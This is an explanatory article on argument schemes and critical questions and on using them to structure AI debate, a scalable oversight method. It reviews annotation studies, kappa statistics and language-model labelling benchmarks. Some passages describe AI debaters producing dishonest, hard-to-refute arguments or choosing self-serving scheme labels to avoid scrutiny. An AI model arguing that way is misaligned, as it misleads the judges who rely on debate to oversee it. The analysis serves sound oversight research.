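# Argument schemes and critical questions as templates for rebuttal in structured debate

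## What argument schemes, critical questions and AI debate are

An argument scheme is a named pattern of everyday reasoning with slots for premises and a conclusion. An argument that fills the slots supports its conclusion without proving it. Philosophers have collected dozens of these schemes, most with a short set of critical questions, each about one way an argument of that pattern can fail. In AI debate, a newer idea from another field, two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a human or a weaker AI judges who won. Combining the two means labelling each argument in an AI debate with its scheme and using the label to determine which objections the other side may raise.

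Take a visitor who asks a passer-by where the city hall is. The passer-by says it lies to the north, and the visitor sets off north. That is an argument from position to know, a scheme that the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton described in 1996. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, sets it out as follows:

- Premise: A is in a position to know whether P is true.
- Premise: A asserts that P is true.
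- Conclusion: P is true.

Walton gave the scheme three critical questions. Is A in a position to know whether P is true? Did A assert P? Is A an honest and reliable source? The first two add little because, as Botting (2018) notes in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, they only concern whether the premises are true. The third raises the source's honesty, which the premises leave out. If the passer-by knows every street in town but deliberately misdirects tourists, the visitor has no reason left to walk north, even though both premises hold.

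### Neither proof nor fallacy

An opponent cannot attack a proof from the axioms of arithmetic, because its grounds are axioms and each step is deductive. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, start from that case to show how different ordinary argument is. Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, discusses the example "if he has a good lawyer, he will be acquitted". He reads it as a rule with exceptions, whereas a standard logic textbook treats it as a strict rule, under which a man with a good lawyer must be acquitted. On Walton's reading, the conclusion holds until an exception turns up, such as a better lawyer on the other side or overwhelming evidence. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible.

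The opposite mistake is to reject these arguments altogether. Walton, Reed and Macagno point out in *Argumentation Schemes* that logic textbooks long classed appeals to expert opinion as fallacies, yet courts depend on ballistics and DNA testimony. They borrow the phrase "necessary but dangerous" to describe such arguments. It is more useful to ask whether a particular appeal to an expert is any good.

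A good argument that follows a scheme creates a presumption, meaning that its conclusion is accepted provisionally until a challenge succeeds. Walton and colleagues describe this as a dialogue between a proponent, who makes the argument, and an opponent, who may challenge it. If the argument fits its scheme and the opponent accepts the premises, she has to accept the conclusion for now. If she then asks a critical question that the proponent cannot answer adequately, she no longer has to accept the conclusion unless the proponent later gives a good answer. The burden of proof, meaning the duty to support a point with evidence or lose the point, shifts between them during these exchanges.

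In *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, Godden and Walton (2007) favour the philosopher J. Anthony Blair's explanation of why accepting the premises should oblige someone to accept a conclusion that might be false. On his account, someone who grants the premises, names no exception and still refuses the conclusion must believe in an exception for which she has no evidence, and so treats the less plausible view as the more plausible one.

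Robert Pinto, another philosopher, objected that plenty of arguments fit a recognised scheme but create no presumption, because a premise is false or the link is weak in that setting. On his view, an argument's force comes entirely from the circumstances. Godden and Walton answer that the same reasoning would disqualify valid deductive forms, which can also have false premises. That seems right as a defence of schemes as standards, but it doesn't show that identifying an argument's scheme helps to assess its force. Godden and Walton themselves agree that nobody can judge the force of a particular argument from its scheme alone. Lumer, a philosopher at Siena, goes further and holds that many of Walton's schemes are fallacious if the purpose of argument is to reach true beliefs.

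According to Godden and Walton, each critical question tests whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion or sufficient for it, and the list for a scheme covers only the common failures. Failing any of these questions counts against an argument, but it may still be bad even if it passes them all.

### Three ways to attack an argument

A critic could attack the visitor's reasoning for going north in three ways. A premise attack is an argument that a stated reason is false or unsupported. For example, the critic could argue that the passer-by got off the train ten minutes ago and doesn't know the town. An undercutter is an argument that the reasons, even if true, do not support the conclusion in this case, perhaps because the passer-by knows the town but sends tourists the wrong way for fun. A rebuttal, in the narrow sense, is a separate argument that the conclusion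 is false, such as pointing out that the map at the station shows the city hall to the south.

People easily confuse undercutters with rebuttals. An undercutter removes the visitor's reason for thinking the city hall is to the north, though the hall may still be there, while a rebuttal gives her a reason to turn round. Prakken classifies the two position-to-know questions about the premises as pointing to premise attacks and the one about honesty as pointing to an undercutter. None of the three points to a rebuttal, so the scheme's list has no question for the map, even though the map is a good objection.

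The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who reads further. Prakken's "undermining" attack is a premise attack, while Pinto's "underminers" are undercutters.

Modgil and Prakken prefer to keep undercutters separate from premise attacks. The alternative is to add "and the passer-by is honest" as a third premise, so that doubts about her honesty become a premise attack. One of their reasons is that this rewriting can have odd results. Prakken's example is the generalisation that men usually have no beard. If it is written as a strict conditional, ordinary logic turns it into "anyone who has a beard is usually not a man", and adding a clause saying that everything is normal does not prevent this. Adding the honesty premise also commits the proponent to defending it.

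An attack can itself be attacked. In Modgil and Prakken's running example, a jogger believes that John was in Holland Park one morning because she saw him there. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which is a rebuttal. We then learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend. This undercuts Jan's testimony, so the jogger's argument stands again. The exchange can be drawn as a tree, with an objection beneath the claim and an objection to that objection beneath it.

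### Where the schemes come from

The earliest precursor of argument schemes is Aristotle's *Topics*, a collection of general principles for finding arguments. One principle is that if being more A is more B, then A is B. For example, if doing greater injustice is a greater evil, then doing injustice is an evil. Most of Aristotle's principles look little like modern schemes, as Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017) acknowledge in *Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications*, though his treatment of analogy is recognisable. Medieval logicians continued the tradition, but it declined during the Enlightenment as the view spread that only deductive and probabilistic reasoning counted as rational.

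Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca revived the study of argument schemes in *The New Rhetoric* (1958), where they used them to analyse everyday and legal argument. The format used today comes from Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis at Northwestern University, which gave each scheme its premises, its conclusion and a matching set of critical questions. Walton analysed twenty-six schemes in that format in his 1996 book. His 2008 compendium with colleagues has sixty-five, nearly all from earlier literature.

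In 2004, after a lecture in Guangzhou, a doctoral student named Wen Xue-Feng asked Walton where these argument patterns came from. He answered that they came from studying many examples of arguments, especially ones associated with fallacies, and looking for common structure. Walton and colleagues concede that they worked in a "rough-and-ready" way, to help students spot weak points. Unlike those students, debaters can have an incentive to choose a convenient label or ask a question in bad faith.

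### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began from a problem in training. Developers can train an AI system on human approval as long as people can tell good output from bad. For hard tasks they often cannot, because the flaw is too subtle or the output too long. The proposal was to have a second AI system point out the flaws. Both systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. (The word "debate" also covers set-ups in which several models discuss a question and then vote. Those have no judge.)

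"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches, average temperatures or Hawaii. The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each will have steered towards the other's weakest point, so the path is evidence about the whole tree.

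AI debate rests on the assumption, stated explicitly by Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie in the debate game than to refute a lie. They support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge limited to quick calculations can handle the class of problems called NP by checking an answer directly. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, it can handle PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is far larger. Real debaters are not perfect, and later work found a serious gap called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can sometimes easily produce a dishonest argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute.

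Much of the theory since then has tried to close that gap by changing the rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice must break her claim into sub-claims and Bob has exactly two moves. Suppose that a claim counts as true if most published papers on it are sound and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If her claim is false, at most half do, so she has mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers. Those make up at least a quarter of the papers she counted in her favour, so if Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mislabelled one. The debate continues on the paper he picks, and the human judges only the last sub-claim.

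The rules also let Bob object that Alice's case is too fragile, and if he shows it, she loses. For example, if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one bad paper would overturn the claim, but Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The guaranteed chances shrink with depth. At one in four per level, they are only one in 64 after three levels, so the protocol has to run many times.

### What a label would add

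AI debate already has rules that limit challenges. In Li and colleagues' version, both sides agree beforehand on how the truth of the sub-claims determines whether the claim is true, so picking a sub-claim attacks a premise. Apart from the complaint about fragility, Bob has nothing resembling an undercutter. This works well for a vote count but much less well for "the passport office says so", where the stated reasons can all be true and the conclusion can still be false.

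A typed node is an argument in the debate tree labelled with the name of its scheme. The scheme comes from a catalogue, which is the set of schemes the debate allows. Suppose Bob cites the passport office's website to support his claim of two weeks, and labels this an argument from position to know. Alice can now ask whether the office is in a position to know, whether the page really says two weeks or two weeks after an interview, and whether the office keeps to the times it advertises. If she picks the second question, the judge has to read one web page.

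*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording the reasoning of AI agents and describes schemes with their questions as "pre-packaged cross-examination". The paper offers a design and makes no claim about performance. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses a procedure in which a judge model picks the scheme that best fits an argument and rewrites the scheme's generic questions to fit the case, without adding facts.

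People have two separate hopes for such labels. The first is that they would limit which challenges are admissible, meaning allowed by the rules against a given typed node. If only the scheme's own questions are admissible, a debater can no longer overwhelm the judge with irrelevant objections. But in the city hall case, this rule would also exclude the map at the station, which is a rebuttal but falls under none of the three position-to-know questions. In the accountability procedure, the list of questions can even be empty when the argument fits only one of the less common schemes, and then nobody could challenge that node at all.

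The other hope is that labels would make judges' checks more uniform, since two judges who face the same question about the same node at least look at the same thing. This only works if they use the same label, and Macagno and colleagues report real arguments that seem to fit two schemes at once. Judges who run the same checks can also make the same mistakes.

A designer could pursue either aim without the other, for instance by giving judges the questions as a checklist while letting debaters say what they like. Both aims face a difficulty that Irving and colleagues noted in 2018. In their game, a debater can win the point by finding one flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. But several weak defeasible arguments often add up to a strong case, and refuting one of them may do little to settle the question. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that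 an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

Anyone who wants to build a debate on schemes has these jobs to do, roughly in this order:

1. Choose a catalogue and settle who assigns a scheme to each argument.
2. Write out the critical questions for each scheme and work out which kind of attack each one makes.
3. Have language models turn the generic questions into challenges about the case at hand.
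4. Decide which challenges are admissible, and what becomes of a good objection that no question covers.
5. Decide who must answer a challenge, and when an argument falls for want of an answer.
6. Give judges a way of scoring the answers on which two of them would agree.
7. Test the typed debate against an ordinary one without labels.

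## Choosing a catalogue and assigning a scheme to each argument

For a catalogue, a designer can use Walton's long list, a table of argument types that Jean Wagemans of the University of Amsterdam built from a few basic distinctions, or a short list written for one subject. If two people would label the same argument differently, the opponent's options depend on who labels it. In the best study so far, trained analysts probably agreed on about three labels in four. Less experienced people have done much worse, and published scores for language models are low, though those models are old.

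### Three places to get a catalogue

Walton's 2008 compendium holds sixty-odd schemes, or 96 if every subtype counts separately. Its great advantage is that most of them come with critical questions, and it is broad enough to cover most of what people say in an argument. But the list is a jumble. Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, in *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, point out that it mixes familiar patterns such as argument from sign with very specialised ones such as argument from arbitrariness of a verbal classification. It also contains composites of other schemes and patterns that some scholars would call fallacies. A debater is unlikely to label its own argument a "generic ad hominem", Walton's name for an attack on someone's character.

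Wagemans calls his system the Periodic Table of Arguments. As Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating Argument Schemes*, explain it, the labeller makes three separate decisions:

- Is the argument first-order or second-order? In a first-order argument, the premise and the conclusion are both simple statements: the suspect was speeding, because he left a long skid mark. In a second-order argument, the premise is about the conclusion as a whole: we use only 10% of our brains, because Einstein said so.
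- Is it a predicate argument or a subject argument? A predicate argument says two things about one subject, as the argument about the suspect does. A subject argument says one thing about two subjects: this restaurant is good, because its sister restaurant is good.
- Are the conclusion and the premise statements of fact, value or policy? Three options for each gives nine combinations.

That makes 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 types, each with a systematic name. "The city hall lies to the north, because the passer-by said so" is a "2 pre FF", a second-order predicate argument with a factual conclusion and a factual premise.

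The table covers every combination by construction, and each decision is fairly simple. Knowing whether a premise is a fact, a value or a policy is useful by itself, because a judge then knows whether to check it against the evidence, against accepted values or for practicality. But the types are too coarse for Walton's questions. A first-order predicate argument from one fact to another might be an argument from sign, from cause or from effect, which can fail in different ways. A designer using the table would need to either add finer labels or write new questions for each type.

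Some catalogues are short lists for one domain, such as Nancy Green's ten schemes for genetics research articles. The critical questions on such a list can be concrete, and the labeller has fewer schemes to confuse. But more arguments will fit none of the schemes, and a short list doesn't guarantee that labellers will agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Visser and colleagues cite an essay-scoring study by Song and others that used only three broad schemes and got kappas from 0.364 to 0.848.

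They also describe a study of school science projects in which Richard Duschl started with nine of Walton's schemes and merged them into four broader classes partway through, apparently to improve agreement. But in a debate, if the merged schemes had different critical questions, the opponent either loses some of those questions or gets some that don't apply.

### One election debate under two catalogues

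Visser and colleagues applied both major catalogues, Walton's 60 main schemes and Wagemans's table, to the first television debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in September 2016. Four annotators on an earlier project had already marked 505 inferences, or steps from a premise to a conclusion, in the transcript of about 17,000 words. Two people trained in argument analysis then labelled the inferences once with each catalogue. Each person labelled 55% of them, so both labelled about a tenth.

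With Walton's schemes they found a label for 491 of the 505. The counts were very uneven, as this selection shows:

| Scheme | Arguments |
| --- | --- |
| Argument from example | 81 |
| Argument from cause to effect | 48 |
| Practical reasoning (an action as a way to a goal) | 45 |
| Argument from consequences | 40 |
| Argument from sign | 38 |
| Argument from verbal classification | 32 |
| Generic ad hominem | 28 |
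| Argument from values | 15 |
| Argument from position to know | 13 |
| Argument from analogy | 8 |
| Argument from expert opinion | 3 |
| No scheme fitted | 14 |

The five most common schemes accounted for about half of the arguments, and 22 of the 60 schemes never appeared. Expert opinion, a favourite of scholars who write about schemes, appeared three times.

The mix also depended on the speaker. Practical reasoning made up 17% of Clinton's arguments and 4% of Trump's, while attacks on someone's character, circumstances or bias made up 7% of hers and 15% of his. AI debaters that quote documents to a judge would presumably rely on sources far more than either candidate did, so it would make sense to count the schemes in a few trial debates before shortening the list.

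Some of the leftover items were barely arguments. In one, Trump said he was opening a building on Pennsylvania Avenue, so he would get to that street one way or another. The earlier annotators may have read his "so" as a sign of inference.

Annotators using Wagemans's table left 85 inferences, or 17%, without a type. An argument gets no type if any of the three decisions fails, and in 73 cases the annotators couldn't tell whether the argument was a subject or a predicate argument. The candidates' broken-off sentences made this harder. Visser and Wagemans have proposed new instructions that merge the first two decisions into a choice among four forms, such as "a is X, because b is X".

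On the inferences that both people labelled, kappa was 0.723 for Walton's schemes and 0.689 for Wagemans's types.

### What a kappa of 0.7 means

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agreed with how often they would have agreed by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agreed, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance if each rater used every label as often as they did but ignored the items' content. We calculate pₑ by multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding up the results.

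In the election study, the two annotators agreed in 98.0% of cases on whether an argument was first-order or second-order, but kappa was only 0.658. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was high here because 481 of the 505 arguments were first-order. Two people who labelled nearly every argument "first-order" without reading it would also agree in almost all cases.

A sample of 50 reproduces both figures. Suppose that the annotators agreed on 48 first-order arguments and one second-order argument, and split over one more. One of them then used "first-order" 96% of the time and the other 98%, so:

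pₑ = 0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.9416

κ = (0.98 − 0.9416) / (1 − 0.9416) = 0.658

Now suppose that the annotator who found only one second-order argument had called that one first-order too. Raw agreement would slip to 96%, but kappa would fall to zero. Zero is the right value, because the two annotators would have agreed on no second-order arguments. This matters for a debate because the rare label may be the important one, and arguments such as "because the expert said so" are second-order.

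Annotators choosing from 60 labels are much less likely to agree by chance. If both used each of Walton's schemes about as often as the full counts suggest, they would agree by chance only about 7% of the time. A kappa of 0.723 then corresponds to raw agreement of about 74%, so they gave different labels to roughly one argument in four. This kappa counts as "substantial" agreement by the usual convention, but in a debate with four typed nodes, two annotators would match on all four only about 30% of the time if disagreements at that rate were independent.

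The sample was also small, at around fifty arguments, so the 0.723 has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 either way, and the gap between the two catalogues could be due to chance. A tenth of the debate would include, on average, less than one of its eight analogies and less than one of its three appeals to expert opinion, so the study provides almost no evidence about how reliably people recognise those two schemes.

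### Finding a label with the Argument Scheme Key

The annotators used a decision tree, which Visser and colleagues later developed into the Argument Scheme Key, modelled on the keys biologists use to identify species. The key has sixty numbered choices, each between two options, and every path ends at a single scheme. *An Online Annotation Assistant for Argument Schemes* (Lawrence, Visser and Reed, 2019) presents a free web tool built on the key and works through one of Clinton's arguments. She argued that people on the terrorist watch list should be stopped from buying guns because anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun.

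- Step 1: the argument doesn't rely on a source's opinion or character. Go to step 17.
- Step 17: the conclusion is about a course of action. Go to step 18.
- Step 18: the argument rests on something other than the outcome of the action. Go to step 19.
- Step 19: it compares the action with a similar or alternative one, and doesn't appeal to an established practice. Go to step 21.
- Step 21: it compares the two actions directly. The scheme is practical reasoning from analogy.

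Classifying the argument of the visitor looking for the city hall takes nine steps. The labeller establishes, among other things, that the passer-by is a source with an opinion and that she is an individual who isn't an expert or a witness. At the last step, numbered 16, the labeller decides whether the conclusion is about a course of action. If the conclusion is "the city hall lies to the north", the scheme is argument from position to know. If it is "walk north", the scheme is two-person practical reasoning. Since the wording of the conclusion can change the scheme even when the evidence is the same, the rules of a typed debate have to fix that wording before anyone labels the argument.

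The web tool stores the labeller's choices in order so that they can go back and correct one. In a debate, the same record would let the two sides narrow a dispute about a label to a single choice, which is much easier to judge than whether an argument is practical reasoning.

Using the Key takes some care, because its two endings at step 25 look swapped. An action that promotes a goal leads to argument from positive consequences, and an action with no explicit goal leads to practical reasoning, yet Visser and colleagues describe practical reasoning as defending a plan on the basis of a goal. The annotators who reached a kappa of 0.723 used the earlier decision tree, and Lawrence and colleagues left tests of the Key to later work.

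### The wrong label brings the wrong questions

Some of the disagreements in the election study clearly arose because a passage could sensibly be read under two schemes. Clinton said that higher taxes on the wealthy would pay for her plans, and that it was time for the wealthy and corporations to pay their fair share. One annotator labelled this practical reasoning, because the tax serves a goal, and the other labelled it argument from values, because the tax serves fairness. Walton's subtype "value-based practical reasoning" would suit the passage well, but the annotators were using only the main schemes.

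The two readings separate at step 17 of the Key. If the labeller takes the conclusion to be "raise taxes on the wealthy", which is a course of action, the argument can't be labelled as argument from values. That label requires reading the conclusion as something other than an action.

Suppose this argument is labelled as practical reasoning in a typed debate. The opponent can ask whether the tax would raise enough money and whether there is a better way to pay for the plans. The proponent answers both questions with revenue figures and comes out ahead. But if her real point was fairness, the judge has heard good answers to questions that had little to do with her argument. Nobody raised the most damaging challenge, which was that the wealthy already pay a fair share.

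In a second case, two people labelled a Swedish newspaper editorial from 1973 that called high unemployment unacceptable from any point of view and concluded that creating jobs was the most important task. One chose argument from consequences, and the other chose argument from popular practice ("most people do this, so it is sensible"). An opponent using the second label would ask whether most people really do it, though the editorial never suggested that they did.

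### Less training and messier text

That example comes from Lindahl, Borin and Rouces Gonzalez (2019), in *Towards Assessing Argumentation Annotation*. They gave two linguistics master's students 30 editorials, minimal instructions and Walton's 30 most common schemes. The students had to find the arguments themselves, and one marked 345 while the other marked 195. They marked the same conclusion 71 times and gave it the same scheme in nine of those cases.

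The figure of nine out of 71 somewhat understates the students' agreement about schemes, because they often attached different premises to the same conclusion and so were labelling different arguments. But even in the 14 cases where all the premises matched, they chose the same scheme only three times. Each student also favoured a label that the other rarely used. For example, one used "argument from evidence to a hypothesis" 105 times and the other six times.

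In *Towards Feasible Guidelines for the Annotation of Argument Schemes*, Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2016) found poor agreement even though an earlier project had already marked the premises and conclusions in the text. Nine graduate students with no background in linguistics or argumentation labelled 30 short persuasive essays, three students to an essay. They chose from eight schemes, which were not Walton's, and a label for "no argument". All three students agreed on 30 of the 302 inferences, and Fleiss's kappa, which allows for more than two raters, was 0.1. Grouping the schemes into three broad families did not significantly change kappa, which is more evidence that a shorter list doesn't solve the problem.

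Musi and colleagues then improved their guidelines, trained two new labellers for two hours, and had them relabel the ten essays with the worst agreement. Their agreement was 0.307, or 0.311 with an expert as a third rater. Visser and colleagues report this as an increase from 0.1, but those ten essays had started at −0.01, so the gain was larger. Some of it would probably have happened without the new guidelines and training, because the ten worst results out of thirty tend to look better on a second attempt. The labellers still disagreed mainly about whether a passage contained an argument at all.

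Musi and colleagues also warn against using the critical questions to identify a scheme, as some earlier projects had done. The questions test whether an argument is sound, and people who use them to choose a label start to confuse making an argument with making a good one. This mistake would be especially awkward in a typed debate, because a weak appeal to an expert might be denied the expert-opinion label just because it was weak.

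An AI debate should be closer to the election study than to the Swedish editorials. The rules can require debaters to write out each premise and conclusion separately, so nobody has to find the arguments in running text. The labellers can be specialists or a model. The studies can't show how reliable labelling is when the people making the arguments care about the label, because neither the candidates nor the essay writers had any reason to disguise a scheme.

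### Language models as labellers

Researchers have been training software to assign schemes to arguments since at least 2011, when Vanessa Wei Feng and Graeme Hirst built a classifier for five common schemes. It was right 63% to 91% of the time when picking out one scheme from the rest, which is easier than choosing among 60 schemes.

In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 46 argument tasks, one of which was to assign a scheme to an argument from an online debate. The models got a definition of each scheme and chose from seven labels: two for connecting means with goals, one for consequences, one for a source's knowledge, one for a source's authority, one for rules and principles, and one for everything else. The score is macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each label and then averages over the labels, so a rare scheme counts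 as much as a common one. Guessing evenly among the seven labels would score about 0.14 at most.

Ajjour and colleagues report separate scores on this task for three open-weight models, and all are poor for a list of only seven labels. With four worked examples in the prompt, Mistral-22b scored 0.23, Qwen3-32b 0.25 and Llama-3.3-70b 0.26. Without examples, Mistral-22b scored 0.24, and the published averages imply about 0.28 for Qwen3-32b and 0.33 for Llama-3.3-70b.

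Performance seemed to drop when models were asked to reason step by step, but Qwen3-32b's score of 0.13 is close to meaningless. The researchers cut off step-by-step answers at 300 tokens (a few paragraphs) and assigned a random label when they couldn't find an answer. Qwen3-32b failed to finish in 78% of cases across the reasoning tasks, so its score mostly reflects random labels.

There are other reasons not to rely on these figures. The three models came out in 2024 and 2025, and the best current ones are far stronger. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the test overall, has no separate score for assigning schemes. Answers also count as correct only if they match the dataset's label, although people often disagree about which scheme fits an argument. Still, the results show that a designer shouldn't assume a model that discusses arguments fluently can also label them. That is a concern for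 the accountability procedure described earlier, which depends on a judge model's choice of scheme.

The same models did much better when there were only two options. Llama-3.3-70b with examples scored 0.91 at picking which of two assumptions linked a claim to a reason, and 0.87 at saying whether a post was a personal attack. This suggests giving a model the Argument Scheme Key one choice at a time instead of the whole catalogue. Mistakes would add up, though. A model that gets each choice right 95% of the time would get Clinton's argument, which takes five choices, right about 77% of the time, and the visitor's, which takes nine, about 63% of the time. Still, a person could check each two-way choice quickly.

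### Writing out the hidden premises

Speakers leave many parts of a scheme unstated. Clinton never said that flying and buying a gun are similar enough to treat alike, but her argument fails without that premise. If nobody writes it down, the opponent has to guess what she is committed to, and she can deny it later.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a program that fills in the unstated parts of an argument. A language model first looks for fallacies, then rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. The model translates the list into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows and removes any premise that no proof needs. Arguments with a formal fallacy skip this check. The model then turns the result back into English and judges whether it is accurate, complete and concise.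 If it isn't, the process starts again with feedback.

They ran the program on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspapers and other sources, including many written by language models. The average reconstruction had eight premises, of which about 41% were implicit, though that share depends on which premises the program counted as missing. Human authors seem to leave more unsaid than language models do, since the implicit share was 52% for a 2010 debating handbook and 38% for ordinary arguments written by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

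Ryu and colleagues tried the program with four general types of argument (deduction, induction, abduction and analogy) and again with Walton's 60. A judge model rated the 60-type reconstructions more faithful to the original in 46.5% of the cases that weren't ties, so the longer catalogue brought no benefit. However, this comparison tested only the reconstruction of arguments, and the main reason to use Walton's schemes in a debate is the questions that come with them.

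The program also creates a problem when it makes everyday arguments pass the logic check, because it adds a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". In the visitor's argument, this premise would be "if the passer-by knows the town and says the city hall is to the north, then it is to the north". Adding it turns the undercutter about misleading tourists into a premise attack, a conversion that Modgil and Prakken advise against. A typed debate can still use such reconstructions, as long as it marks the added premise as the scheme's own step and doesn't count it among the facts the proponent has asserted.

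Training on reconstructions also seems to help models with other argument tasks. Ryu and colleagues trained two small models on the reconstructions before training them on seven tests of critical thinking, and both did better on all seven than without this step. Several of the gains were under one point, but on a test of legal argument the scores rose from 47.2 to 58.5 and from 54.7 to 62.9. This might be an easy way to prepare a labelling model, though none of the seven tests involved assigning schemes.

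### Settling on a list and a labeller

For a debate on a known subject, the most sensible start is probably a short list from Walton's catalogue that keeps his critical questions but drops the dozens of schemes that never come up. Two schemes that are easy to confuse can be merged if their questions are similar. If the questions differ, the list should keep both schemes and explain how to tell them apart. Wagemans's distinction between facts, values and policies could be a second, independent label on each premise. Agreement on that label, measured by kappa, was 0.778, higher than for either full catalogue. The list also needs a label for arguments that fit no scheme, with some general questions attached, or a debater could avoid every challenge by arguing in an unusual way. This approach leaves open whether the schemes have any authority as standards of good argument.

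Letting proponents label their own arguments takes little extra work, and they know best what they meant. But they also benefit from choosing a scheme whose critical questions are easy to answer. A debater who relies on one economist's forecast could call it an argument from cause to effect and avoid all questions about the economist. A model may also reach a claim by one kind of reasoning and defend it with another, in which case even an honest label describes only the defence. Opponents have an incentive to choose schemes with harder questions, and a judge who has to label every node has less attention left for the answers.

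A reasonable compromise is for the proponent to propose a label and fill in all of its slots, while a separate labeller works through the Key without seeing the proposal. If the labels match, the debate continues. If they differ, the opponent may use both lists of questions. In the case of Clinton's tax, the opponent could then raise the challenge about fairness whichever of the two labels the proponent had proposed. The drawback is a longer list of possible challenges on some nodes, about one in four if the two labellers agreed as often as the annotators of the election debate.

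Before relying on any of this, a designer should have two people label the same trial arguments and check their agreement on each scheme, because overall kappa can be good even when nobody recognises a particular scheme. The trial set should deliberately include extra examples of rare schemes, since a random sample would contain too few. At the rate found in the election debate, it would take about 5,000 arguments to collect thirty appeals to expert opinion.

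## The critical questions for expert opinion, analogy and consequences

Once an argument is labelled with a scheme, the opponent works from the critical questions listed for that scheme, so the debate depends heavily on how good those questions are. The standard questions for expert opinion, analogy and consequences can help an opponent find serious weaknesses, but they overlap, miss some obvious objections and sometimes let a proponent answer "yes" without giving any support.

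An invented debate shows all of this. A town has forty diesel buses, and its council has to decide whether to replace them all with electric ones next year. The proponent gives three arguments for doing so:

- A transport engineer says the electric buses will cope in winter.
- The neighbouring town of Eastbrook switched successfully.
- Running costs will fall.

### Expert opinion

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives the scheme for the first argument in roughly this form:

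- Major premise: E is an expert in a subject that includes statement A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

Here E is the engineer, and A is the statement that the buses will cope in winter. Walton's original 1989 version had a separate premise that A belongs to the expert's subject, and its conclusion was only that A "may plausibly be taken to be true". The newer major premise combines two claims, that the engineer is an expert and that winter performance is part of her subject, and an opponent may want to accept one and deny the other.

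Before asking any questions, the opponent should check that the argument fills every slot in the scheme. If the proponent had written only "experts say the buses will cope", there would be no specific expert E to ask about. According to Walton, unnamed experts are among the most common problems with everyday appeals to expertise.

Walton's list has six questions:

| Name | Question | Weakness it can reveal |
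| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | The source is well known or senior but doesn't know enough |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | The source is an expert in something else |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | The proponent has misquoted or stretched what the expert said |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | The expert is biased, dishonest or careless |
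| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Other experts disagree |
| Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | The expert is guessing |

Walton lists further questions beneath these six, including three about whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious. He puts them under expertise in the 2014 paper, but they fit much better under trustworthiness.

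In the bus debate, the opponent does best with the opinion question. The engineer wrote that the buses could cover 200 km a day at −5 °C, but the town has a week or two at −15 °C every winter, so her statement doesn't imply the proponent's conclusion. A good answer would close that gap, for example by pointing out that she also gave a range of 160 km at −15 °C, that thirty-four of the forty buses drive less than that in a day, and that the other six can recharge at midday. A bad answer would be that she has thirty years' experience and stands by her report. That answers the expertise question instead, and a judge who hears a confident reply could easily miss the switch.

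The proponent has no trouble with the trustworthiness question, because the engineer works for the council and has no ties to a bus manufacturer.

Walton's 1989 list included a useful question that the modern list omits, whether the expert's opinion is consistent with any objective evidence available. The modern backup question is only about whether the expert had evidence. If the council's own records showed that a borrowed electric bus broke down every cold morning last January, the opponent could raise them directly under the old question but would have to fit them under a different question in the new list. The station map in the city hall example had the same problem.

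Some philosophers think no list of critical questions can fix the weakness of arguments from expert opinion. Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that an expert's word gives weak support or none, citing evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance. He reduces the scheme to "E says A, therefore A". Walton replies that this leaves out the other premises, and that people should question experts instead of deciding whether to trust them. His advice is sensible but doesn't fully answer Mizrahi, since an expert could pass all six questions in a field where experts usually forecast badly. An opponent in the bus debate should ask how accurate earlier forecasts of winter range were, and would have to raise this under the expertise question.

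### Wagemans's reordering

Wagemans criticized the six questions in 2011 because it is often unclear which part of the scheme a question is about. The opinion question, for example, seems to concern both premises. He also found it unclear when an answer is good enough, since four of the questions call for a yes or no, the expertise question for a degree, and the opinion question for a whole statement. He added that the backup question concerns only whether evidence exists, not how good it is.

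He rearranged the questions as reasons that a proponent might need to give. Applied to the buses, his version looks like this:

- The buses will cope in winter.
  - An expert, the engineer, says that they will.
    - She is an expert in the relevant field (expertise and field).
    - A source proves that she said it (opinion).
  - If she says so, that makes it acceptable that they will.
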